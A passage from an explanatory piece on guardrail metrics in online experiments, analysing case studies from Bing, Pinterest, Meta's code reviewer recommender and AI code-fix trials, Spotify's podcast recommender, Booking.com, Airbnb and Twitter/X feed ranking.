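Reviewers can also ask for a different version of the change. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a test in which Bing let advertisers add extra links to their ads that took people straight to the relevant part of a site. The aim was to increase revenue per user without harming the main engagement metrics. Revenue rose, but the engagement metrics got worse, probably because the links took up more of the page.

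Bing then reduced the average number of advertisements per search to make up for the extra space. The links still increased revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year, and the effect on users was now neutral. Bing would have lost this revenue if it had strictly vetoed the original version. If it had used a weighted sum with a low enough weight on user engagement, it would have launched the original and caused avoidable harm.

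This worked because Bing could keep the links and remove the probable cause of the harm. To find such a fix, a team needs to know why a guardrail fell, and diagnostic metrics such as the height of the advertisements on the page can help. The revised version is a new treatment, so it needs its own test, including on guardrails that the original passed.

Sometimes the gain and the loss come from the same setting, and no fix can separate them. The team can then test several values of that setting and choose one. *PinRec* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. The PinRec model picks candidate Pins, which Pinterest's usual ranking models then order. Engineers can give it an "action budget", which sets the share of candidates it should pick for each desired user action, such as saving or clicking on a Pin.

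On the home feed, every variant kept 20% of the budget for other actions, such as visits to outside websites, and split the remaining 80% between saves and clicks. Saves got 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the total budget, and clicks got what was left of the 80%. Pinterest tested all five splits on each of two versions of PinRec, one of which could also predict several future Pins at once, and compared them with control groups that didn't use PinRec.

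As the budget moved from clicks to saves, people saved more of the Pins that PinRec picked and clicked on fewer. The results trace a trade-off curve, where a team can get more of one action only by giving up some of the other. If saves were a guardrail with a fixed margin, the team could choose the variant with the most clicks among those that kept saves within that margin.

For each version, Pinterest instead chose the variant that did best on "fulfilled sessions", meaning visits where the user takes at least one action. The simpler version's chosen variant increased fulfilled sessions by 0.21% and clicks across the site by 1.76%. The other version's increased fulfilled sessions by 0.28% and time spent by 0.55%.

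The curve shows the tradeoff at each split but not which split is best. Pinterest chose using fulfilled sessions, which count a visit with one click the same as a visit with ten saves. A company that cared more about saves could reasonably pick a different variant from the same results.

Picking the best of several variants tends to exaggerate the gain. If five variants had the same true effect and each group were as large as the control group, the best result would overstate that effect by about 0.8 standard errors on average. A new test of the chosen variant would give a fairer estimate and another check of the guardrails.

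### Guardrails that protect revenue and engagement

Many guardrails protect the company more directly than its users. Spotify notes that revenue is often a guardrail when an experiment isn't meant to increase it, and lists shorter sessions among the reasons for rollbacks.

Guardrails on revenue and time spent are useful because a company has to fund its service, and a drop in either metric may mean the service has become worse. But they can also block an improvement if the old version made money or held people's attention by serving them badly.

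The Bing bug that raised queries and revenue is an extreme case. Suppose Bing had accidentally released the bug to everyone and later tested a fix. If the fix simply reversed the bug's effects, it would lower queries by at least 9% and revenue by at least 23%, and almost any revenue guardrail would block it. A guardrail against lower views would also have blocked YouTube's 2012 change of approach.

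A veto can keep a company on whichever version it already has. If the music service already had change A, removing it would raise the return rate but cut listening by almost 4%. A guardrail on listening could block the removal, just as the guardrail on the return rate would have blocked the launch. A weighted sum in money doesn't have this problem, because if adding A is worth $3 million, removing it costs $3 million.

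But a company using a weighted sum can still reject the Bing repair if revenue and queries carry most of the weight. If every part of the score measures business results, better recommendations raise it only if they improve those results during the test. So that quality can outweigh revenue, the company needs to include a direct measure of quality, such as survey satisfaction or completed tasks, with enough weight to change a decision.

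Small revenue losses are a more common obstacle than losses of 23%. According to Kohavi, it wasn't unusual in 2013 for an experiment at Bing to unintentionally raise or lower revenue by 1%. A rule against any statistically significant fall in revenue could therefore block many changes to search quality, especially in large tests.

A margin suits this problem better because it lets the company state how large a loss it would accept in exchange for better quality. Before a test, the music service might agree to give up at most 0.5% of listening if the share of users who call their recommendations worth their time rises by at least 2 percentage points. It would then test listening for non-inferiority with a margin of 0.5%. It would also have to drop any separate check for deterioration in listening, because that check could block a launch over a loss the service had agreed to accept.

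Reviewers can then judge individual cases by asking, as Rydberg suggests, how large the loss is, whether it will last, and whether the guardrail affects what users get from the product or is only a proxy that might not matter. The answers will depend partly on who gives them. Someone whose bonus depends on revenue has little reason to approve the Bing repair, so the decision should go to a person responsible for both revenue and quality.

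The company should also record the quality improvements that its revenue and engagement guardrails block. A harmful launch may eventually show up in complaints or lost users, but users can't complain about missing a better recommender they never saw. If the same guardrail keeps blocking changes that users prefer in surveys, the company has grounds to widen that guardrail's margin or look for another way to earn the revenue.

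## Three experiments on Meta's code reviewer recommender

When an engineer at Meta changes code, a colleague usually has to check the change before it goes live, and Meta's review software suggests who should do it. Rigby and colleagues tested three changes to these suggestions in 2022 and 2023. Meta launched all three, including one that breached a guardrail.

### The task and its metrics

An engineer who has finished a change opens its page in the review tool, describes it and chooses who will check it. The page lists five suggested reviewers, with the best match first. The engineer can click on a suggestion, type another name or assign a whole team. Suggestions that load slowly are of little use, because the engineer may already have typed a name.

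Meta (2022) reported on its engineering blog that in early 2021 the median change waited only a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter waited as much as a day longer. In a company survey, engineers whose slowest reviews took longer were less satisfied. The team therefore wanted to shorten the time in review, and it used viewing time, which is how long reviewers spend looking at a change, as a guardrail against careless approval.

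The metrics changed roles from test to test:

| Metric | More accurate suggestions (2022) | Less busy reviewers (2023) | One named reviewer for team reviews (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 and Top-3 accuracy | Goal | Guardrail | Not used |
| Clicks on suggestions | Goal | Guardrail | Not used |
| Loading time of suggestions | Goal | Not used | Not used |
| Reviewers' workload | Not used | Goal | Not used |
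| Time in review | Guardrail | Guardrail | Goal |
| Viewing time | Guardrail | Guardrail | Guardrail |

For Top-N accuracy, a suggestion counted as a match if the suggested reviewer commented on the change or took another action, such as accepting it. The team treated accuracy as a goal when it was trying to predict reviewers better, and as a guardrail when it was willing to lose some accuracy to spread the work among reviewers.

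### More accurate suggestions

Meta's 2018 recommender relied heavily on who had written or edited the code in question. Engineers complained that it suggested the wrong people, including some who had moved to other projects. It was also slow, because it had to look up the author of each line.

The new recommender ranked candidates with a machine-learned model, using only data it could look up quickly. The most important input was how long a candidate had spent viewing the author's changes in the past 90 days, which accounted for 34% of the model's predictive power. The number of reviews assigned to the candidate accounted for 31%, and the candidate's own changes to the same files for only 5%.

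In spring 2022, Rigby and colleagues randomly assigned 82,000 code changes to the old or the new recommender.

| | Old recommender | New recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 43.40% | 52.54% |
| Top-3 accuracy | 59.05% | 73.24% |
| Loading time, 90th percentile | 4.43 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Loading time, 99th percentile | 12.37 seconds | 1.26 seconds |
| Changes with suggestions | 38,247 | 41,692 |
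| Changes where the author clicked on a suggestion | 6,420 | 8,179 |

Neither time in review (p = 0.33) nor viewing time (p = 0.58) changed significantly, and Meta gave the new recommender to all its engineers that summer.

The paper reports 27.4% more clicks with the new recommender (8,179 against 6,420), but the treatment group also had 9% more changes with suggestions. Authors clicked on a suggestion in 16.8% of such changes with the old recommender and 19.6% with the new one, a relative rise of about 17%.

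Some of the additional changes may reflect a real benefit, if the new recommender found candidates where the old one found none, but that can't explain all of them. An even split would put about 41,000 changes in each group, and the treatment group had at least 41,692. Even if the total was close to 82,500, an imbalance this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests. A check on group sizes should have flagged it. The cause may be harmless, and an imbalance of a few percent couldn't produce a 14-point gain in accuracy.

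Rigby and colleagues attribute the extra clicks to faster loading, since code authors saw the suggestions before choosing someone else. That is plausible, but the suggestions also became more accurate, and the test can't separate the two effects. A third group that received the new suggestions at the old speed could have separated them.

The accuracy gain is also less useful than it looks. Top-3 accuracy rose by 14 points while clicks rose by only about 3 per 100 changes, so the recommender was mostly getting better at suggesting people who would have done the review anyway. Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern at Microsoft and the software company JetBrains, where more than half the time, recommenders based on expertise suggested people who were already obvious to the author.

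According to the blog post, the new recommender also increased the number of changes reviewed within 24 hours by 1.5%. This can be consistent with the lack of a significant change in time in review, because the test compared averages, and a few very long reviews can make an average too noisy to reveal a small improvement. But Meta gives no confidence interval for the 1.5%, so it may also be due to chance. Engineers were unhappy about slow reviews, so the 75th percentile of time in review would have been a better guardrail than the average.

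### One named reviewer for team reviews

Some authors assign a change to a whole team, either because anyone on it could do the review or because they don't know whom to ask. Each member may then assume that someone else will do it, which psychologists call the bystander effect.

In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues tested a remedy on 12,500 authors. When authors in the treatment group assigned only a team, the software also assigned one of the three best-matched people, chosen at random. In the control group, the team remained the only reviewer.

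Time in review fell by 11.6% (significant at the 1% level). Viewing time mattered more as a guardrail here than in the 2022 test, because a named reviewer can clear an unwanted review by approving the change unread. Viewing time didn't change significantly (p = 0.37), and Meta launched the remedy for all changes assigned only to a team.

One engineer objected that the named reviewers would have less time for other work. Rigby and colleagues then examined changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant difference between the groups in how long those changes spent in review. They were right to check this, but the same people review changes for authors in both groups, so the comparison could miss a delay that affected both.

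### A score that favours less busy reviewers

Review work at Meta is unevenly spread, and the 2022 recommender could make this worse because it tended to suggest people who already did many reviews. In winter 2023, the team tested a version that gave some preference to less busy people.

The idea of balancing reviewers' workloads came from Microsoft. *WhoDo*, a 2019 paper, describes a recommender that Microsoft tried on five code repositories. It included load balancing because earlier recommenders kept suggesting the same experienced developers. Reviews became 14% to 21% faster, depending on the project. Ericsson tried something similar but abandoned it after examining 47 changes and finding no reduction in workload or delay.

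Meta's version divides a candidate's existing score by a penalty for workload:

new score = old score / e^(θ × workload)

The setting θ controls the strength of the penalty. At zero, workload has no effect. Meta chose 0.1.

Suppose the formula measures workload in hours spent reviewing over the past seven days. Ana is the best match for a change, with a score of 0.9, but has spent 10 hours on reviews. Ben scores 0.5 and has spent 2 hours.

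- Ana: 0.9 / e^(0.1 × 10) = 0.9 / 2.72 ≈ 0.33
- Ben: 0.5 / e^(0.1 × 2) = 0.5 / 1.22 ≈ 0.41

Ben moves ahead of Ana. If θ were 0.05, Ana would stay first, with a score of about 0.55 to Ben's 0.45. When θ is 0.1, about every seven extra hours of reviewing halve a candidate's score, so someone half as well matched as Ana would need about seven fewer hours to tie with her. The formula works only with positive scores, because dividing a negative score by a larger penalty would move a busy candidate up the list.

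The engineering team agreed to the test only after three compromises. The test kept θ small, reordered only the five people the existing recommender had already picked, and let the author choose the reviewer. At worst, the best match moved from first place to fifth. At Microsoft, by contrast, developers had complained about requests to review changes from other projects.

### The backtest and the live result

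Before the live test, Rigby and colleagues backtested three measures of workload on 1.2 million reviews from early 2023. The table compares each version with the 2022 recommender.

| | Top-1 accuracy | Workload of the first suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest: meetings in the next seven days | −21.7 points | −1.5% |
| Backtest: review activity in the past seven days | −20.6 points | −57.1% |
| Backtest: time spent reviewing in the past seven days | −21.4 points | −72.8% |
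| Live test: time spent reviewing in the past seven days | About −5 points | −18.1% |

The team chose time spent reviewing because it reduced workload the most, then ran the live test on 28,000 authors, half in each group. Workload and accuracy each fell by only a quarter as much as the backtest had predicted.

The backtest overestimated the fall in workload because it was based on who would be first on the list, but authors in the live experiment could pick someone else.

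The backtest's accuracy estimate was too pessimistic for a different reason. The reviews dated from early 2023, when engineers were already using the 2022 recommender, and some code authors had presumably picked whoever it listed first. The backtest therefore scored any new order lower where it differed from the old one. In the live test, authors saw the new order and some followed it.

The complete results were as follows.

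| Metric | Role | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, first suggestion | Goal | Decrease | −18% (p < 0.01) |
| Workload, first three suggestions | Goal | Decrease | No significant change (p = 0.19) |
| Top-1 accuracy | Guardrail | Fall of less than 21 points | About −5 points |
| Top-3 accuracy | Guardrail | Fall of less than 20 points | −5.3 points |
| Clicks on the first suggestion | Guardrail | No decrease | −10 points (p < 0.01) |
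| Clicks on all suggestions | Guardrail | No decrease | No significant change (p = 0.09) |
| Time in review | Guardrail | No increase | No significant change (p = 0.75) |
| Viewing time | Guardrail | No decrease | No significant change (p = 0.85) |

Clicks on the first suggestion fell from 30% to 20%, which breached the guardrail. Rigby and colleagues conclude that code authors accepted a less busy reviewer who had reasonable expertise, but skipped one ranked first only because of a low workload. The click data fit this explanation, although code authors may have had other reasons for moving down the list.

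The percentages are puzzling because the paper describes them as shares of all changes, but in the 2022 test authors clicked on a suggestion in only about 20% of changes with suggestions. Clicking may have become much more common by 2023, or the figures may be shares of clicks. If they are shares of clicks, authors in the treatment group chose the first of five names exactly as often as they would have at random, which would mean the new order did not help them.

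### The decision to launch

Meta gave the new version to all its engineers, mainly, according to the paper, because the workload of the first-choice reviewer fell. The paper takes this as evidence that work was spread more evenly. Accuracy also fell far less than the team had allowed for, and overall clicks and review times did not change significantly. Code authors still saw the same five names, so anyone who disliked the first suggestion could quickly choose another.

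A strict veto would have blocked the launch, but there was a good case for an exception because the guardrails conflicted. The team had agreed that the first suggestion could match the actual reviewer up to 21 points less often, and it's hard to see how that could happen without reducing clicks on it. Total clicks are a better measure of whether the list was useful. The paper mentions only total clicks when describing the plan, but its results table lists both kinds as guardrails. Clicks on the first suggestion would have worked better as a diagnostic metric.

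The 18% reduction is weaker evidence of a benefit than it appears. Rigby and colleagues describe it as the difference in cases where the author selected the first suggestion, and the new recommender changed which cases those were. Suppose that out of 100 changes in each group, control authors choose the first suggestion 30 times, and those reviewers have spent an average of 5 hours on reviews that week. Treatment authors choose it 20 times, and those reviewers have spent an average of 4.1 hours, which is 18% less. For the other ten changes, treatment authors choose busier experts, whom the new recommender has moved lower on the list, and the 18% is calculated without those experts' hours.

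This concern is supported by the workload for the first three suggestions, which fell by only 2.8%, a change that wasn't significant. The new version was also meant to spread work evenly across all reviewers, but the test didn't measure how evenly it was spread. Rigby and colleagues suggest that future research could follow this over several years. Unlike Microsoft, they didn't find that reviews got faster.

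The tolerances for accuracy were poor margins because they came from the backtest and so roughly matched the losses the team expected. Top-1 accuracy in the 2022 test was 52.5%, so a 21-point fall would leave 31.5%. That is well below the 43.4% of the 2018 recommender, which Meta had replaced partly because engineers complained about its suggestions.

The actual fall of about 5 points erased more than half of the 9 points gained in 2022. A real reduction in workload may have justified that, but the team could have decided in advance how large a fall to accept. If it had set a margin of 4 points, for example, to keep most of the earlier gain, the new version would have failed.

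### Harm that the guardrails could miss

All three tests used 99% confidence intervals. This stricter standard suits tests with several goal metrics, but it makes harm to a guardrail metric easier to miss. If a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a loss of a given size 80% of the time, a 99% interval would detect it only 46% of the time.

This may have mattered for total clicks in the workload test. The paper gives a p-value of 0.09 but not the direction of the change. If clicks fell, a one-sided test for harm (an inferiority test) would have given a p-value of about 0.045, which is a second breach at the 5% level.

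Rigby and colleagues treat the non-significant results on time in review and viewing time as signs that the changes were safe. But the paper gives p-values without the estimated effects, so readers can't calculate how large a loss each test could have missed. If the standard error for viewing time was 2.5%, a 99% interval would extend about 6.4% in each direction, and the test would usually miss a 5% fall.

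Viewing time, even measured precisely, would be a poor indicator of review quality. An expert may find a bug in two minutes that a less experienced colleague misses in twenty. When the workload test moved less experienced people up the list, viewing time could have risen while reviews got worse. It could also have stayed flat if those people read more slowly but other reviewers rushed.

The recommenders also used viewing time as an input. The 2022 version favoured people who had spent a long time looking at the author's earlier changes. If those people tend to read slowly, choosing them would raise average viewing time and could hide a rise in careless approvals. The 2023 version ranked people lower if they had spent many hours reviewing, so it may have favoured fast readers.

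A more direct guardrail would be the share of large changes that reviewers approve after only a brief look. SmartBear has recorded viewing time in its review tool since 2006 to find reviewers who spent too little time for the size of a change. Average viewing time can miss these cases because a few long reviews can offset many rushed ones.

The experiments had no guardrails for some possible effects, such as gender bias in reviewer selection. Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2023) found that code authors at Google chose men as reviewers more often than women, and that recommenders trained on past choices repeat this pattern. Rigby and colleagues expect workload balancing to help, because women with fewer reviews would move up the list, but they didn't report whether it did.

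### AI-written fixes and slower reviews

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial at Meta that used the same guardrail, viewing time. The trial tested a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes code to address it, which the code's author can accept with a click. The team worried that the tool would slow reviews down, so they counted an increase in viewing time as harm, whereas in the recommender tests a decrease counted as harm.

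The first trial ran from October 17 to November 21, 2024. Authors and reviewers in the treatment group could see fixes written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the control group had no AI fixes. Time in review rose by 5.5% (p = 0.029) and viewing time by 6.7% (p < 0.001). The total time from publishing a change to closing it rose by 3.0%, but this wasn't significant (p = 0.095). Meta withdrew the tool and investigated.

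The AI's fixes were designed to save authors work, but reviews took longer when the page displayed more of them, even if the reviewer neither approved nor rejected them. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's code before accepting the change.

The team then collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen but kept them visible to authors. In a second trial, from late November to December 2024, time in review was 0.4% higher than in the control group (p = 0.86) and viewing time was 1.2% higher (p = 0.66). Authors applied the fixes for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7% in the first trial.

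Maddila and colleagues conclude that the new design is safe. It probably helped, since reviewers no longer had the AI's code in front of them. But the p-values imply 95% intervals of about −4% to +5% for time in review and −4% to +7% for viewing time, so the second trial can't rule out an increase in viewing time as large as the 6.7% in the first.

The first trial also shows a drawback of the stricter 99% standard, under which the 5.5% increase in time in review would have counted as "no significant change". The team would still have caught the problem through viewing time, which was evidently sensitive enough to detect extra reading within five weeks, so the flat results in the recommender tests are somewhat more reassuring, at least about large changes in how long people read.

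### Counting mistakes instead of minutes

None of these guardrails measured whether reviewers caught mistakes. Meta also records how often engineers have to reverse a change and how often a change causes a production incident, meaning a failure in a live product. Both measures more closely track the problems that reviews are supposed to prevent.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) uses these two measures to judge RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. Meta wrote in its 2022 blog post that every change needed a review "without exception". Since then, AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the share that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell. RADAR estimates the risk of each change, has a language model read the code and sends anything that looks risky to a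 person. By May 2026 it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and added over 331,000 of them to the codebase.

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer problems even if humans had reviewed them. Adams and colleagues say the comparison isn't a causal estimate. To get one, Meta could randomly send some of the changes RADAR would approve to human reviewers and compare the results.

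Reversals could also have served as a guardrail in the recommender experiments. Suppose engineers normally reverse 1% of changes. An experiment with 41,000 changes per group, like the one in 2022, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 1.17% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Incidents are probably too rare to use this way. If one change in 10,000 caused an incident, each group would have only about four, and even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance.

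## Quality changes found in music, travel and social media recommenders

In 2019, Spotify tested a recommender that increased podcast streaming by 29%. Researchers who analysed the data found that listeners heard a narrower range of subjects. By the time they published this finding, Spotify had released the recommender to everyone.

### Spotify's podcast experiment

Spotify wanted more of its music listeners to try podcasts. From April 18 to May 2, 2019, it tested two ways of filling the "Podcasts to Try" row near the top of its app's home screen. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had not streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before.

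Users in the control group saw a row of the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. Users in the treatment group saw a row of ten that a machine-learned model picked based on their music listening and demographic information. The row disappeared once a user streamed or followed any podcast.

The recommendations were designed only to increase podcast listening. Podcast streams per user rose by 28.90%, from about 0.077 to 0.099. The share of users who streamed at least one podcast rose even more, by 36.33%, so the whole gain came from people who would otherwise not have listened, and the average listener streamed about 5% fewer podcasts than the average listener in the control group.

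Spotify assigned users in blocks of several thousand, and the treatment blocks had about 1% fewer users on average than the control blocks. The difference was statistically significant, and Holtz and colleagues suspect it came from random errors in generating the personal recommendations. It is too small to explain a 29% rise in streams.

### Measuring variety with entropy

Spotify's podcasts carried tags from 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. To measure how varied each person's listening was, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

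H = −Σ s ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's streams in one category, and the sum runs over every category the person listened to. Take two invented users who each stream four episodes:

- Maya streams four comedy episodes. Her only share is 1, so H = −1 × ln(1) = 0.
- Leo streams two comedy episodes, one about news and one about sport. His shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so H = 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.35 ≈ 1.04.

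Someone who listened equally to all 13 categories would score about 2.56.

Among users who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the treatment group. Part of this difference may come from how podcasts are tagged. The formula divides each stream evenly among a podcast's tags, so a user who streams a single episode tagged both "Comedy" and "Stories" scores 0.69, while Maya scores zero for her four comedy episodes. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

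### Two misleading averages

Someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, as Maya does. The new recommender led more people to listen, so fewer users scored zero for that reason, and average entropy across all users rose by 21.16%. This roughly matches the two published changes among listeners, since 36.3% more listeners with 11.5% less entropy on average gives 1.363 × 0.885 ≈ 1.21. A guardrail on average entropy across all users would have passed easily.

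Looking only at listeners avoids the zeros but creates another problem. Spotify randomly assigned users to a recommender, but it didn't randomly decide who listened. The treatment group's listeners include people who would have ignored the popular podcasts, and their habits may differ from those of other listeners. In this invented example, the new recommender doesn't narrow anyone's listening:

| | Control | Treatment |
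|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 |
| People who listen with either recommender | 10, with average entropy 0.6 | 10, with average entropy 0.6 |
| People who listen only with the new recommender | None listen | 4, with average entropy 0.3 |
| Average entropy across all users | 0.060 | 0.072 (+20%) |
| Average entropy among listeners | 0.600 | 0.514 (−14%) |

Both averages changed only because four more people started listening.

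Holtz and colleagues tried to solve this by estimating the effect on people who would have listened with either recommender, and found that entropy fell by 0.070 in this group. The estimate assumes that the new recommender did not deter anyone from listening. It also assumes that, among treatment users of the same age, gender and account age, people who would have listened anyway have the same average entropy as those who listened only because of the new recommender. The second assumption makes the estimate essentially the original comparison between listeners, adjusted for those three characteristics. The estimate would be wrong if new listeners tend to try one show and stop.

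Based on the published percentages, about 27% of the treatment group's listeners listened only because of the new recommender, assuming it deterred nobody. These extra listeners could account for the whole fall in average entropy if their own average was about 43% lower than that of the control group's listeners. That difference is large but possible among people trying podcasts for the first time. The new recommender probably did narrow some people's listening, though by an uncertain amount.

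### More variety across users

Each listener's choices became narrower, but listeners differed more from one another. Holtz and colleagues measured this diversity across users by comparing each person's mix of categories with the average mix in their group, and found that it rose by 5.96%. Streams were also less concentrated on the most popular podcasts. Both results are to be expected, because the control version recommended the same ten popular podcasts to everyone in a demographic group. The 5.96% figure covers only people who listened, so it has the same weakness as the entropy comparison.

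A podcast maker outside the charts might therefore consider the new recommender an improvement. "Diversity" is also too vague a name for a guardrail metric, because in this experiment it rose or fell depending on whether the researchers measured variety within each listener's choices or differences between listeners.

Holtz and colleagues mention no guardrail on diversity, so it seems to have been analyzed later. Spotify released the new version to all users in late May 2019, even though individual diversity had fallen. The released version no longer had a fixed position near the top of the screen.

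### Narrower listening or a better match

Lower entropy isn't necessarily a loss. Someone who finds a history podcast they love and never tries another category has lower entropy than someone who samples three popular shows from different categories and likes none of them, but may be better off.

Holtz and colleagues are concerned about long-term effects. They cite a 2020 study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. That study was observational, so it may only show that people who like Spotify explore more of it. The podcast experiment can't settle the question either, because it ran for only two weeks. Long-running tests of notifications have found effects that take much longer to appear.

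The effects on streams and diversity shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. This is only slightly reassuring, because Spotify removed the row for a while and then gave everyone the new version, so the two groups no longer had different recommendations. The data show that two weeks of personal recommendations didn't permanently narrow people's tastes, but they don't rule out that two years of them could.

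The results of other experiments differ even in the direction of the effect. Claussen and colleagues (2019) also found that personal recommendations narrowed what individuals consumed. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but reduced diversity across users.

A survey asking listeners whether the podcasts were worth their time would have helped to show whether the 11.5% fall in entropy was a loss to them or the result of better-matched recommendations. Without that survey, a fall of this size is worth investigating but is a weak reason to block a launch.

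### Booking.com's backtests and live results

At the travel site Booking.com, many machine-learned models that looked better in backtests did not improve the business. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez describe the company's experience with about 150 models in *150 successful machine learning models* (2019). They judged the models with randomized experiments on business metrics such as conversion (the share of visitors who make a booking), customer service requests and cancellations.

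In one analysis, Booking.com took models that had already proved their value in an experiment and compared each with a proposed replacement. For each pair, it calculated the difference in a backtest score and the difference in a business metric with live users. The correlation between the two differences was −0.1, according to *Surprise*, a Data Science Central article about the paper. A better backtest score was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the replacement would do better with live users.

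The sample was small. Data Science Central counts 46 comparisons, but part of the paper reproduced in Motohashi's slides, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), refers to 46 models, which would make 23 pairs. With 23 pairs, a 90% confidence interval would run from about −0.44 to +0.26, so a modest positive relationship is still possible. The analysis also covers only replacements good enough to test on users, so backtests could still be useful for rejecting bad models. The paper calls offline performance "just a health check".

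Bernardi and colleagues suggest four explanations for the missing gains. One is that a product may already have gained all it can from better predictions. Another is that two good models may agree so often that few users see any difference. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. The two models then differ for only about 15% of users, which may be too few for an experiment to detect a gain.

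The third explanation is that very accurate predictions can unsettle people. The fourth is that a model can become too good at increasing a proxy. One of Booking.com's models learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a person was looking at. People clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but the model reduced conversion. Bernardi and colleagues think the choice overwhelmed people. The extra clicks were a sign of difficulty, as was the extra activity caused by the Bing bug.

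Booking.com already judged its models partly by conversion, so it didn't need a special guardrail or a later analysis to detect the harm. The published accounts don't report whether the company launched the hotel model, but a team that judged the model by clicks would have had good reason to launch it.

### What a slower page costs

A more elaborate model can also make pages slower. Booking.com measured how slower pages affect conversion by deliberately delaying them for some users, without testing a new recommender. According to *150 successful machine learning models*, raising latency by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. This result can help teams choose a margin for a latency guardrail. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a team willing to lose 0.1% of conversion could accept pages about 6% slower.

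Booking.com also has a way to separate a model's speed from the quality of its output, using three groups:

| Group | Does the system run the model? | Do users see its output? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |

The difference between B and A is the harm from the delay, and the difference between C and B is the benefit of the output. The difference between C and A is the net effect, which the company should use to decide whether to launch. If the output raises conversion by 0.4% but the delay lowers it by 0.5%, the company should reject the model as it is, but it has good reason to try a faster version. Booking.com made its models faster by computing some predictions in advance and by preferring models with fewer parameters.

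### Recent examples from Airbnb

Backtests can still mislead travel companies. *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes a model that Airbnb uses to rank listings based on what each guest has done on the site. Updating the model's output in real time instead of once a day improved its backtest score by more than 5%, but brought no gain with live users. The ranker had started to show people listings they had already viewed. This probably raised the backtest score because guests often book a place they have looked at before, but many would have found it again without help. Because of the live result, Airbnb did not adopt real-time updates.

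*OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different risk in Airbnb's system for choosing cover photos. A photo of a nearby attraction may get many clicks but mislead guests about where they will be staying. Airbnb therefore uses an AI model to remove unrepresentative photos, then chooses among the rest by predicted clicks. In live tests, the system increased the number of people who booked from search results by 0.35%.

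Filtering the photos before guests see the result protects them from a harm that Airbnb foresaw. But the filter will make some mistakes, and neither clicks nor bookings will reveal them. Reviews and complaints after the stay would be better guardrails, as in Airbnb's test of hiding the house rules at checkout.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Outside researchers can ask users about a feed even when they can't run an A/B test on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Twitter, now X, from February 2023. The researchers had 806 American users install a browser extension. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

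Participants then rated the tweets, which appeared in random order so that people couldn't easily tell which feed each came from. For each tweet, the questions included whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to feeds, so the audit can show how people rated the two selections, but not how months of using either feed would affect them.

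Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed to those in the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would have a higher rating than a random one from the newest-first feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, people preferred the newest-first feed by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranked tweet would have the higher rating only about 45% of the time.

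The ranked feed also had more tweets that expressed anger (up 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (up 0.24). People felt worse about their opponents after reading its tweets. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, even though its political tweets were less in line with what people said they wanted.

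The researchers registered the survey question before they collected the data, so they didn't pick it afterwards to suit the results. But the question was not a guardrail in a Twitter experiment, because the ranking was already live and there was no launch decision for the audit to change.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. A guardrail based on surveys of what people want would not detect some of the hostility that concerned the researchers, because some readers want to see it.

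The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. People also rated each tweet separately, whereas on Twitter they can scroll past what they dislike.

### Replies as a misleading signal

A later study suggests why engagement differed from users' stated wishes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed.

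The posts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking favoured when selecting from those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the average correlation between replies and values was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. Because X weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes, an angry reply could count strongly towards showing the user more posts like the one that provoked it.

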